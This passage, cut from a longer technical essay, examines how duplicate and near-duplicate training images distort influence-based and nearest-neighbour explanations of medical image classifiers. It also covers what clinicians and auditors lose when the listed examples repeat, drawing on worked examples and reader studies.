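times the effect of removing one. Here $h$ is the leverage of a single copy, meaning how strongly its own target value affects the model's prediction for it. In the example $h = 0.2$ and $c = 4$, so the factor is $3.2/0.2 = 16$, which matches 0.8 divided by 0.05. The factor is always larger than $c$, and it grows without limit as $c\,h$ approaches 1, when almost nothing except the copies determines the model's prediction for that image.

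Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite effect, cancellation, where removing two images together changes the prediction less than removing only one. This can happen when the two images shift the prediction in different directions.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) attributes the problem to information that training images share. Deleting one image removes only what the model could not learn from the others, so the shared information stays in the model.

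The Shapley value shares credit more fairly by averaging an image's contribution over every order in which the images could join the training set. In the ridge example, each copy of A gets 0.2, a quarter of 0.8. That is four times its leave-one-out score, but B still ranks first.

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) models an extreme case, in which the training set consists of groups of interchangeable images and a single image teaches the learner everything about its group. If every group has at least two images, every image's leave-one-out influence is exactly zero. A real network wouldn't produce exact zeros, but its scores could be so small that the randomness of retraining would determine which images appeared on the list. The paper is about choosing training data rather than explaining classifiers, and it doesn't claim that real images meet its assumptions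 exactly.

### The influence of a whole group

Group influence is the change in a prediction after removing a set of training images at once. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that for related images it is often larger than the sum of their separate influences.

Adding up the copies' separate scores requires no retraining, but the total can be far too low. In the ridge example, the leave-one-out scores of A's four copies add up to 0.20, still below B's 0.25. Their influence-function scores add up to 0.16, above B's 0.125 but only a fifth of the true 0.8. Only the representer-point scores add up to 0.8, because that method starts by splitting the prediction into parts.

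Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such sums on real data. They used logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records used to predict whether diabetes patients would be readmitted. For each dataset, they made 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most groups consisted of similar examples, to try to make the estimates as bad as possible. They then retrained the model without each group.

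The summed influences ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect. For identical copies in a model with two classes, Koh and colleagues showed that the true effect is, to a good approximation, at most $1 + \sigma/\lambda$ times the sum, where $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss without the penalty. In the ridge example, this limit is $1 + 4/1 = 5$, and the copies of A reach it exactly.

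The order can be wrong when this factor differs greatly between groups. The factor is largest when few other training examples resemble the ones removed. A rare tumour whose only images come from one patient would be such a case, so a summed score could seriously underestimate that patient's importance. This is an inference from the formula, since none of the five datasets contained medical images.

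Koh and colleagues left open whether sums would work as well for neural networks. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the sum for every pair of examples in a group. The resulting estimates tracked the effects of retraining much better than plain sums did on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. For classifiers, the formula treats two similar examples as redundant if they have the same label and as complementary if their labels differ.

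The correction from Heo and colleagues would not fix the ridge example, however. It comes from the curvature of the quantity under study, and a prediction that is linear in the weights has no curvature. The value would stay at 0.16 because the error lies in the estimated shift of the weights, which the correction leaves unchanged.

A group with more images doesn't necessarily have more influence either. In one case study by Koh and colleagues, which used sentences written by many people, the number of examples a writer contributed (up to 35,000) did not predict that writer's influence on the model's test performance. A patient with 40 slices in the training set could likewise matter less than a patient with two.

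### Copies that stay on the list

Masking lowers the score of every copy, but the copies still fill the list if nothing else scores higher. Identical images with the same label have the same embedding and the same gradient, so they get the same score under every method in the table, except that TracIn's full sum over training steps can separate them slightly because training uses them at different times. When one copy reaches the top of a list, the others take the next places until the list is full.

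*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measures both effects on text. After four near-duplicates of a record were added to the training data, the five largest influences on that record came from the record itself and its near-duplicates, so they would have filled a top-5 list. But a record's influence on itself averaged 0.495 when it had near-duplicates, compared with 1.410 for unique records. The most influential training example scored 9.1 times as high as the second for unique records, but only 1.3 times as high for records with near-duplicates.

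Other studies of language models fit this pattern. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much better a model predicts a text when that text was in its training data, and finds that many texts with low scores have near-duplicates. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant training texts make it harder for attribution methods to find the texts that support an output.

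How far the copies fall depends on the size of the model's error. With $c$ copies of A, the error on each is $1/(c+1)$, so the gradients of well-fitted copies get shorter as $c$ grows, but mislabelled copies can keep long gradients. Suppose the training set has one slice from each of ten patients, all with the embedding $(1, 0)$ and the correct target of 1, and three copies of an eleventh patient's slice, with the same embedding but a wrong target of 0. The weight is then 10/14, or 0.71, and the error is 0.29 on each correct slice and 0.71 on each mislabelled copy.

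For a test case at $(1, 0)$, deleting one correct slice lowers the prediction by 0.022, while deleting one mislabelled copy raises it by 0.055. If the software sorts by absolute influence, the three copies take the first three places. If it shows only images that support the prediction, the copies don't appear unless the classifier gives the test case the same wrong label. A large network may also memorise the wrong label, more easily if the slice appears three times per pass through the data. The copies' gradients then shrink too.

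So far, the claims about images in this argument come from algebra alone. The closest measurement on medical images is the noise test by Sarvmaili and colleagues, in which influence functions, TracIn and representer points rarely returned the original version of an altered training image.

Masking alone can't explain that result. If the test case is A, at $(1, 0)$, B's score is zero and every copy of A ranks above B. To push A off the list, another image must lie in a similar direction and have a larger error. The experiment can't show how much masking contributed. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) rejects this kind of test for influence methods because the test assumes that the network has memorised every training image.

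### Effects on the classifier itself

Copies can also change the predictions that the software explains. In *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) started with 100 random points in each of two classes and added copies of some of them. When they drew 70% of the copies from one class, the decision boundary moved towards the other class. At one level of duplication, accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the class with more copies and fell from 85% to 61% on the other, while overall accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. When they drew the copies evenly from both classes, overall accuracy moved up or down by only two or three percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few points.

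Aghabagherloo and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen copies to CIFAR-10 did not considerably improve accuracy. Accuracy fell when they combined the copies with adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to mislead it. They did not test medical images, but if a brain collection has many more copies of gliomas than of meningiomas, a classifier trained on it may label too many borderline cases as gliomas. A nearest-neighbour list will then support that label with copies of the same few gliomas.

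They also cite an audit by Barz and Denzler that found many copies shared between CIFAR-10's training and test sets. This is another reason to doubt the "No" for duplicates in the HD-Explain data summary.

The face-recognition study *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) offers a good design for a direct test on brain scans. It compares a training set that has had its duplicates removed with one that has had the same number of randomly chosen images removed. Without this control, a change after removing copies might come from having fewer images.

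### Augmented versions

Whether augmentation can add copies to the list depends on when it happens. Some developers create the altered versions before training and store them as separate files. A slice with nine altered versions then has ten entries in the training set, and any of them can appear on a list. Others alter each image at random whenever training uses it, then discard the result. The network still trains on many versions, but the training set has only one entry per original.

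The ridge example shows the difference if all versions of an image have the same embedding. If the training set stores four versions each of A and B, both weights are 0.8. Deleting one version of A lowers the prediction by 0.05, and deleting one version of B lowers it by 0.025, so a leave-one-out top-3 list contains only versions of A. With augmentation during training, A and B have one entry each. Deleting an entry removes every version the network would have seen, so the effects are 0.5 and 0.25, and the list is A followed by B.

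A still ranks ahead of B when both have four versions. In this example, masking reverses the order only when the images have unequal numbers of copies. Unequal numbers are realistic because developers often make extra versions of images from rare classes to balance the training set. Each version of a rare tumour image would then get a lower leave-one-out score than if it were the only version.

Sarvmaili and colleagues write that they used augmentation "to increase the number of training data samples". This sounds as if they stored the augmented versions, but it isn't conclusive.

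Versions of one image don't start with the same embedding, but training tends to bring them closer together:

1. The network sees a slice and a rotated version of it, both with the label "high-grade".
2. The loss is low only if both get a high score for that label.
3. The last layer computes the scores as $W f(x)$, so the two sets of scores agree when $W$ times the difference between the embeddings is close to zero.
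4. Training therefore adjusts the earlier layers until rotation hardly changes the parts of the embedding that $W$ uses.

This doesn't make the embeddings identical. In a network with four classes and 512 entries per embedding, at least 508 independent directions have no effect on the scores, and the versions can differ in all of them. A nearest-neighbour search measures distance in those directions too. Some training methods directly penalise the distance between the versions' embeddings, and with a network trained this way, the stored versions of a slice would very probably be its nearest neighbours.

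Flipping affected the embedding version of HD-Explain less, which fits this account because Sarvmaili and colleagues trained their network with flips. But they didn't compare it with a network trained without flips, so the result doesn't prove that training caused the difference.

### Several images of one patient

Neighbouring slices of a tumour behave like imperfect copies. Their embeddings are usually close, so if one slice is near the test case, the next few probably are too, and they can fill a nearest-neighbour list as the copies of A did.

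Under leave-one-out, the slices mask each other to the extent that they contain the same information. If only one of them passes through dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, the others can't replace it, so it may keep a high score for test cases with the same feature. Patients with many similar slices tend to lose places in the list to patients with one or two, just as A lost to B. These are deductions from the ridge model, not measurements on medical lists.

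The list of explanations sometimes includes an earlier image of the test patient. This can happen when a hospital trains a classifier on its own archive and then uses it on a patient who returns for a follow-up scan. If an earlier slice from that patient is in the training set, a nearest-neighbour search is likely to rank it first, because the skull and the tumour's position are the same. The radiologist may take this close match, with its matching label, for a precedent from another patient, when the label is the test patient's own earlier diagnosis. If that diagnosis was wrong, the classifier may have learned the error, and the old label will then seem to support the same mistake. If a low-grade tumour has since become high-grade, the old label was right at the time but is now misleading.

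The same thing can happen when researchers test an explanation tool on the merged brain collection, where nearly all the traceable test patients also have slices in the training set. The tool could then perform worse for patients the network has never seen. Li and Oluwadare measured how much this kind of overlap inflates classification accuracy, but how much it inflates the results of explanation tests is unknown.

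*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) shows how strongly one related training image can affect a prediction. Its method, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call downsampling, trains many networks on random subsets of the data and compares the results with and without each training image. Scores above 0.4 almost always belonged to near-duplicates or to photographs from a set taken together, especially in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences the study found were below 0.4. The method in *Datamodels* (2022) also trains on random subsets, and it can be used to check for leakage because a test image's highest-weighted training images can reveal that it has a near-duplicate in the training set.

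Random subsets reduce masking but don't remove it. If each of the other images in the ridge example has a 70% chance of being in a subset, the average effect of one copy of A rises from 0.05 to about 0.10, still well below B's 0.25.

A patient with many earlier slices can therefore be harder to detect than a patient with one. If 12 nearly identical slices of the test patient replace the four copies of A, deleting one slice lowers the prediction by about 0.006, while deleting all 12 lowers it by 0.92. B, an image of someone else, still has a score of 0.25 and ranks first. With two more images like B in the training set, a top-3 list would show three other patients, although the test patient's own slices would together contribute more to the prediction than those three images combined.

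## What a clinician loses when the examples repeat

Five slices labelled "high-grade glioma" can look much the same to a radiologist whether they come from five earlier patients or one, although five patients would usually support the diagnosis better.

### Five patients or one

The argument that redundancy within a list misleads the reader has three premises:

1. Several past cases with the same diagnosis support it for a new patient more than one past case does.
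2. Several images of one patient count as little more than one case.
3. The display doesn't show that the images come from one patient.

The conclusion is that the reader overrates the support. Bayes' rule shows how large the error could be. If $P_0$ is the probability of a high-grade tumour before the radiologist looks at the list and $P$ the probability afterwards, then

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{P_0}{1-P_0} \times \Lambda^m$$

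Here $m$ is the number of independent past cases, and $\Lambda$ is the likelihood ratio of each. A likelihood ratio of 2 means that such a case is twice as likely to turn up if the new patient has a high-grade tumour as if the patient doesn't. Take $P_0 = 10\%$ and $\Lambda = 2$, both invented for illustration:

| Independent cases | Odds | Probability of a high-grade tumour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
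| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

A radiologist who takes five slices of one patient for five patients would believe 78% when the list supports only about 18%.

The words "little more" in the second premise matter because further images can add something. In *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*, Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023) found a benefit from several photographs of the lesion awaiting diagnosis, where a second picture can make up for poor lighting in the first. But the extra pictures in a list of examples show an earlier lesion whose diagnosis is already on record, and they cannot correct that diagnosis if the biopsy was misread.

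If the $k$ images only partly overlap, we can roughly treat them as measurements that all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another. They then count as about $k / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$ independent images. Five images with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 cases, which raises the 10% to about 20% instead of 18%.

### Images chosen because they fit

Someone who builds explanation methods might reply that the list is meant to explain the classifier, not to provide evidence about the patient being diagnosed. If five training slices from one patient did the most to raise the "high-grade" score, a list of those five is correct, and replacing four of them would make it less accurate.

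That is a good defence of the scores but a weaker one of the display. Even someone who only wants to understand the classifier would want to know that its answer depends on one earlier patient, and they can't learn that from five unmarked pictures. Clinicians also hear, as in the review by Spada and colleagues, that the pictures are precedents, which would make them evidence about the patient.

A more serious problem than repetition is that the software chose the images because they fit, so they were never independent. Under Bayes' rule, five matching labels count as evidence only if they could have been different, and with some methods they couldn't. In the representer-point formula, an image's weight for the class "high-grade" is positive only if its own label is "high-grade". In most image networks the last embedding has no negative entries, so the similarity between two images can't reverse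 that sign. Every image that raises the "high-grade" score in these networks is therefore labeled high-grade, whatever the new patient has. Each label has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither one nor five should change the probability of high-grade disease. A reader who counts the labels on such a list will overrate the evidence even if no image repeats.

Nearest neighbours are different, because the search ignores the labels and some of the five could have been low-grade. The labels then work like a small poll of earlier patients whose images resemble the new one. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the share of high-grade tumours among such patients as $(s+1)/(m+2)$ when $s$ of $m$ have that label. Five out of five gives 86%, and one out of one gives 67%. (The rule starts from 50%, so these figures are not comparable with the table above.)

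So for nearest neighbours the number of patients matters, though less than the jump from 18% to 78% suggests. Even 86% is probably too high, because training placed these same images near others with the same label. The neighbours may also come from the wrong patients. Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, point out that most retrieval systems find the image that looks most similar, which may not be the most similar in disease and severity.

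### What the display hides

Software can easily leave out where the images came from. *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system* (Baldi, Murace and colleagues, 2009) describes a search engine for close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Its screen showed the 24 most similar images, each with a coloured dot for the diagnosis, and a button opened a fuller report. The archive held 288 images of 94 melanomas, about three per tumour, and 21,155 images of 18,160 benign moles, about 1.2 per mole.

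If images appear in proportion to their numbers in the archive, six black dots (melanoma) represent about two tumours, while six green dots (ordinary moles) represent about five moles. Someone counting dots would therefore overrate the support for melanoma much more than for a harmless mole. That could lead to unnecessary surgery, although it might also prevent a missed cancer. The archive's totals don't measure how often one melanoma filled several places on a screen.

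Radiology archives can also contain several scans from the same patient. Spada and colleagues list a retrieval study of eye socket masses with 142 MRI scans from 48 patients, about three scans per patient.

Exact copies may waste space on the list without misleading many readers, because two saved versions of one slice look the same to anyone. Two slices a centimetre apart, or two photographs of a mole in different light, are harder to recognise as repeats. Experts disagree even about how similar two images are. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists rated the top five chest CT scans retrieved for each of 50 cases on a five-point scale. One gave a 4 or 5 to 53% of the scans and the other to 76%. They weren't asked whether two scans showed the same person, so this is only a hint that readers would disagree about that too.

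### The same list for every glioma

Repetition across cases causes a different loss. Take the extreme version, in which the software shows the same three images whenever the classifier returns "glioma":

1. Once the radiologist knows the label, the list is completely predictable.
2. To notice that a label is wrong, the radiologist needs something that tends to differ between correct and incorrect "glioma" labels.
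3. The list is identical for both.

The list therefore can't help to spot the error. In symbols,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{label}, \text{list}) = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{label})$$

Suppose the classifier labels 100 patients "glioma" and is wrong about ten of them. With the fixed list, the risk of error is 10% both before and after the radiologist looks at the images. Now suppose the software shows each patient's nearest neighbours instead, and that at least one neighbour has a different diagnosis for eight of the ten wrong labels but for only nine of the 90 correct ones. The label is then wrong for eight of the 17 patients who have such a neighbour (47%) and for two of the other 83 (about 2%). These numbers are also invented, but they show how a case-specific list could help the radiologist identify the labels most likely to be wrong, which a fixed list can't do.

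There is some evidence that similar images can contain information the label lacks. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval*, Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) took networks trained to recognise only three skin diagnoses and tested them on a collection with eight. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results come first. Diagnoses based on retrieved images scored 0.368 and 0.403 in two comparisons, against 0.184 and 0.198 for the networks' own class probabilities. Example-based explanations limited to the training set could not have shown diagnoses missing from it, so their gain would probably be smaller.

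Clinicians sometimes react to an explanation that looks wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, describes two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, as a safety check should. A fixed list of examples would look equally convincing next to correct and incorrect labels.

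An explanation can help clinicians find some kinds of error but not others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared several types of explanation for software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type let radiologists verify individual lesions and find local errors, but it did not help them judge the classification logic as a whole. By analogy, a list of examples that repeats for every glioma might help a clinician understand what the classifier associates with gliomas in general, but not help them check a particular patient's label.

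Repetition is rarely as complete as in this argument. Even the baselines with the lowest coverage in the brain-scan and tissue experiment didn't show one fixed list per class, and the differences between their lists could still contain information about the patient. The argument applies to the extent that the label alone determines the list.

#### Can typical images still help?

A radiologist who is shown the same three typical gliomas again may still notice that the tumour on the new scan looks nothing like them, which could well expose a wrong label. Information about a whole class can also be used for teaching. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) found from heatmaps that their network relied on the area outside the lesion more for actinic keratosis, a sun-related growth, than for other diagnoses. They then taught medical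 students to look for sun damage in the surrounding skin, and correct diagnoses of this growth rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

This comparison is useful, but the information about the patient comes from the patient's own scan and the radiologist's ability to compare it with the examples. An atlas of typical gliomas would serve just as well, without giving the impression that the software had searched for matches to this patient. A poor match is also ambiguous, because an unusual glioma looks different from typical ones even when the classifier labels it correctly.

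The value of retrieved images over ordinary reference material may be modest. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025), radiologists in training classified lung diseases with and without a retrieval system. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 53.6% with retrieval, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). In a study of the same software by Haubold and colleagues, residents improved significantly, from 18.4% to 33.6%. Those residents couldn't consult any other source when working without retrieval. The readers in the 2025 study could, and the paper suggests that this may explain why they gained relatively little.

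#### Clinicians who see few cases

A clinician who uses the software twice a month may never notice that the images repeat. If one training image appears on 5% of all lists, someone who reads ten cases has about a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice. After 100 cases the chance is 96%, but the clinician would still have to remember the image to notice the repeat.

Repetition harms the radiologist in the glioma example even if the radiologist doesn't notice it, because the list fails to distinguish right labels from wrong ones on the first case. Not noticing probably makes this worse, since a clinician who knew that every glioma gets the same three pictures would treat them as an illustration of the label and look elsewhere for confirmation.

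### What happened when clinicians used similar images

Whether readers overrate repeated lists can't be settled with algebra, because it depends on how people judge them. Reader studies come closer to answering this, although those on similar images have had conflicting results even on whether the images help.

In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (2023), Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues asked one dermatologist and eight residents to diagnose 100 skin photographs each. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same photographs again, this time rotated by 180 degrees and shown next to six similar images with coloured edges indicating their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 62% to 85%, and confidence rose from 3.11 to 3.86 on a five-point scale. On wrong answers, confidence barely rose, from 2.72 to 2.90.

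The researchers removed follow-up images of the same lesion from the retrieval results "to maximize the diversity". This eliminated an obvious source of redundancy, so the study's findings provide little evidence about the effect of redundant lists.

The readers corrected 224 wrong answers and changed 20 right answers to wrong ones. Twelve of those 20 new answers matched the most common diagnosis among the six images. These 12 decisions, out of 900, are the closest the study comes to showing that readers counted images. Even in these cases, the readers may have been swayed by what the images showed rather than by how many shared a diagnosis.

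A larger experiment found that showing readers similar images with known diagnoses did not improve their accuracy. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each diagnosed skin photographs first without help and then with one of several kinds of support, three of which came from the same network. Showing the network's probability for each diagnosis raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Readers took an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the thumbnails as the test went on.

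Several differences could explain the conflict. Gassner's readers saw six images with prominent coloured edges, while readers in the larger experiment saw thumbnails in a mobile interface, and the retrieval systems also differed. In Gassner's study, the most common diagnosis among the six images was correct 89% of the time, so a reader who ignored the pictures and copied that diagnosis would have been right more often than the average reader who looked at them. The improvement may therefore have come largely from the labels. If so, a fixed set of pictures for each diagnosis could have helped almost as much, provided the software chose the right diagnosis. Gassner's study had no group that saw only the predicted label, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures. Seeing the photographs a second time may also have helped.

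#### A study with recurring examples

In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), the examples almost certainly repeated. Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked in three stages, first alone, then with a network's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared regions of the new image with prototypes taken from training images.

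The network had 65 prototypes, and the researchers reduced each image's explanation to about four of them. That makes around 260 places across the explanations. If the network used all 65 prototypes, each would appear in about four explanations on average, and if it used fewer, those would appear in more. This is an inference from the design, as the study didn't measure repetition.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and examples |
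|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Answers within the network's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |

The estimate helped a great deal. Adding the examples didn't significantly change error or agreement with the network, but it slightly raised confidence. Self-reported trust fell, but not significantly. Four of the ten participants did worse with the examples than with the estimate alone.

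One participant couldn't understand why some examples came from "gestations completely different" from the one on the screen. The researchers had deliberately let prototypes serve several age groups, and this reuse may have contributed to the confusion.

The study also did not find that examples made people rely too much on the network. Nicolson and colleagues counted over-reliance when participants moved towards the network's estimate even though their own first estimate had been better. With the examples on screen, the opposite mistake was more than twice as common. But no participant had training in judging fetal age by eye, and all of them saw the same images three times, so practice may explain some of the changes. The study had no version with fresh examples for every image, so the effect of the recurring ones is unknown.

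#### Pathology

In tissue diagnosis, most of the evidence concerns whether the tools work and whether people like them. Spada and colleagues mention two search tools for microscope images, SMILY and Yottixel, which showed that similarity search is feasible, but no such tool is in widespread diagnostic use. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues cite work in which letting pathologists refine the search themselves increased their trust in it. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, describes a survey of pathologists by Evans and colleagues in which 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but those explanations highlighted regions of the image and did not show other cases. None of this establishes whether similar images make pathologists more accurate, or whether redundant ones mislead them.

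### Trust in wrong answers

There is good evidence that clinicians can be misled, which makes it more plausible that a list of repeated examples causes overconfidence. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues altered the network's probabilities for some cases to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the genuine probabilities but fell by 6.3 with the altered ones, which also made experts less accurate.

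Explanations don't reliably prevent this. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about written, visual and combined explanations. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation types, though 88% had agreed that it is important for software to explain its diagnosis.

A display that makes a diagnosis look well supported can lead clinicians to rely on it too much. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer decisions in an online experiment. High confidence scores substantially increased trust but also led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. With low scores, participants agreed with the software less and took longer. Five matching slices might have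 the same effect as a high confidence score, since both suggest strong support. But a reader has to judge the strength of that support from the pictures, without a number, and may stop looking at them, as in the large skin study.

Other results are too mixed to settle the matter by analogy. Of the 13 studies of explanations and performance in the 2026 scoping review, five found an improvement over the same kind of software without explanations, six found no effect and two found harm. Where explanations help, the gain can be small. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin images with software that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with software that gave none. A list of examples is a less explicit kind of explanation, so its effect could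 be even smaller.

These reader studies show that clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice and that similar images sometimes improve diagnosis. None of them varied repetition, so they can't show whether five slices of one patient persuade a radiologist more than one slice does, or whether images from five patients persuade the radiologist more than either.

A direct test would show every reader the same patient's scan, the same label and the same number of example images. One group would see images of five earlier patients, a second would see five images of one patient, and a third would see those same five images with a note that they show one patient. Comparing the last two groups would test whether it matters that readers aren't told the images come from one patient. To test repetition across cases, researchers could show some readers the same examples each time a diagnosis came up and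 others new examples for each patient, then count how many wrong labels each group noticed.

Such a test would need many wrong labels. If readers accepted 50% of them with one kind of list and 60% with another, detecting the difference with 80% power at a 5% significance level would take about 385 independent judgements of wrong labels in each group. In Gassner's study, the most common diagnosis among the six images was wrong in only about 97 of the 900 readings. One reader's judgements also tend to resemble each other, so the test would need more than 385 per group.

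## What an auditor loses when the examples repeat

A clinician sees one list at a time, but an auditor can compare hundreds and is much more likely to notice that the examples repeat. Unlike the clinician, the auditor is asking whether the classifier and its training data are good enough for patients in general.

Auditors of medical classifiers differ in how much of the training data they can see. A manufacturer's engineers audit before a sale and have all the training images and labels. A regulator, or in the EU a notified body (an organisation that checks devices before they go on the market), relies heavily on the manufacturer's documents. A hospital audits software it uses or might buy, and independent evaluators, such as university researchers, work with whatever access they can get. The manufacturer loses the least when examples repeat, because its engineers can open the training folder.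 For a hospital, the listed examples may be the only view of the training data.

Auditors can use the lists to look for wrong labels, reliance on scanner marks or other irrelevant cues, the sources behind a decision, and patient groups missing from the data.

### Sixty images in a thousand places

Suppose a hospital's auditor samples 200 explanations, each listing $k = 5$ training images. Those lists have 1,000 places, but only 60 different images appear in them. If the training set has 10,000 images, the auditor has not seen the other 9,940 or any errors in them.

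The difference matters when the auditor reports a result. Say a radiologist checks the images and finds no wrong labels. For $m$ images drawn at random, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

If an auditor checks a sample of training images and finds no wrong labels, the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong labels in the training set is 0.3% for 1,000 images and just under 5% for 60. When the same 60 images fill 1,000 places in the explanations, an auditor who counts places instead of distinct images would report at most about 30 wrong labels in a training set of 10,000, when there could be more than 480.

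The images are not a random sample either, because the explanation method chose them. Influence functions tend to select images that the network fits badly, so 60 correct labels among them are more reassuring than 60 among randomly chosen images. A nearest-neighbour search tends to return typical images, where label errors are probably rarer. If the 60 images come from only 12 patients with one biopsy each, the auditor has checked 12 diagnoses, and the limit rises to 22% of patients.

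Sampling more explanations helps only if new images keep appearing. The Good–Turing formula from statistics gives a rough forecast: the chance that the next place shows a new image is about the number of images seen exactly once, divided by the number of places so far. If five of the 60 images appeared only once, that chance is 0.5%, and another 200 explanations would add about five images. (The formula assumes independent draws, which the places on one list are not.)

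Even a very large sample can leave most of the training set unseen. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Barshan and colleagues, about 90% of the training images never appeared on any influence-function list.

### What stays hidden

Repeated examples most directly hinder the search for wrong labels, since nobody can correct a label on an image that never comes up. The merged brain MRI collection contains ten pairs of near-duplicates with conflicting labels, and an auditor whose list shows only one image of a pair can't see the conflict. A manufacturer can avoid relying on lists by scoring every training image against itself, as Garima and colleagues did, but a hospital without the training set can't.

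Deliberate tampering is harder to find. Hammoudeh and Lowd list it as a source of abnormal training data, along with measurement errors, labelling mistakes and unusual but genuine cases. An attacker may add images designed to change only a few specific predictions. These images might rank first in the explanations for the targeted patients and in no others, so an auditor who checks 200 randomly chosen explanations could easily miss them.

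To find irrelevant cues, an auditor looks for something the listed images share besides the disease. Suppose 20% of the high-grade training patients have a certain scanner mark on all their images. The mark would appear by chance on all five listed images about once in 3,000 lists if the images came from five unrelated patients, but once in five lists if they were slices of one patient. Redundancy can therefore produce a false alarm, because slices of one patient share the scanner, the brightness and the position of the head whether or not the network uses them.

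Repeated examples can hide a cue that the network uses, such as a mark in the image. A good test is to compare the training images listed for patients with and without the mark. But if the software shows the same class-level images for both groups, the auditor will find no difference, even if the mark changes the network's probabilities.

Repeated images also distort counts of data sources. If one outlier from a second hospital appears on all 200 lists, that image alone gives the hospital 20% of the places. An auditor might conclude that a fifth of the support for the classifier's decisions comes from the second hospital's patients. The 20% may correctly describe how often this one image matters, but the auditor can't learn anything from it about the hospital's other images.

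The lists are weak evidence, at best, that a patient group is missing from the training data. If 5% of the training patients were children, 60 images from 60 randomly chosen patients would include no child only about 5% of the time, so finding none would suggest that the true share is lower. If the images came from only 12 patients, the chance of seeing no child would be 54%, and their absence would tell an auditor almost nothing about how rare children are. A table of the patients' ages would show this directly, if the manufacturer has one and will share it.

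### A recurring image as an alarm

Repetition can help with debugging. A training image that appears in the explanations for many different patients may be mislabelled, an outlier or a duplicate, and the auditor finds it without searching the whole training set.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trace influence analysis to this kind of search, by statisticians looking for outliers in regression. They illustrate the problem with points generated from the line $y = 2x$ plus one outlier at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. In a version small enough to check by hand, with four correct points at $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$ and the same outlier, least squares gives a slope of 0.24 instead of 2.

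We delete each point in turn, refit the line and record how the predictions change at $x = 1$ to $5$. If we rank the points at each $x$ by how much deleting them changes the prediction, the outlier comes first at 3, 4 and 5, and the point at $x = 1$ comes first at the other two. The outlier misses the original line by 3.52, but so does the correct point at $x = 4$, because the outlier pulled the line away from it. Someone looking only for large errors would suspect both points equally, but the correct point at $x = 4$ never comes first in the rankings.

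In the two-class example by Barshan and colleagues, influence functions ranked only six training points first for any test point, while relative influence ranked 66 first. An auditor looking for bad data would much rather start with those six points.

A recurring image still needs investigation before anyone deletes it:

1. Ask a radiologist to label the image without seeing its current label.
2. Look for copies and for other images of the same patient.
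3. Retrain without the image, and then without the whole source group, and compare the predictions.

The manufacturer can correct a wrong label, but deleting a correctly labelled image of a rare tumour could remove the network's only example of that tumour. In a nearest-neighbour search, the image may be a hub, meaning it is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other images, and have nothing wrong with it.

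Looking for images that recur across explanations also misses some errors, because memorised images with wrong labels, or copies that mask each other, may never rank high. The data may therefore still contain errors even if no image recurs in an audit.

### One list for debugging, another for the clinician

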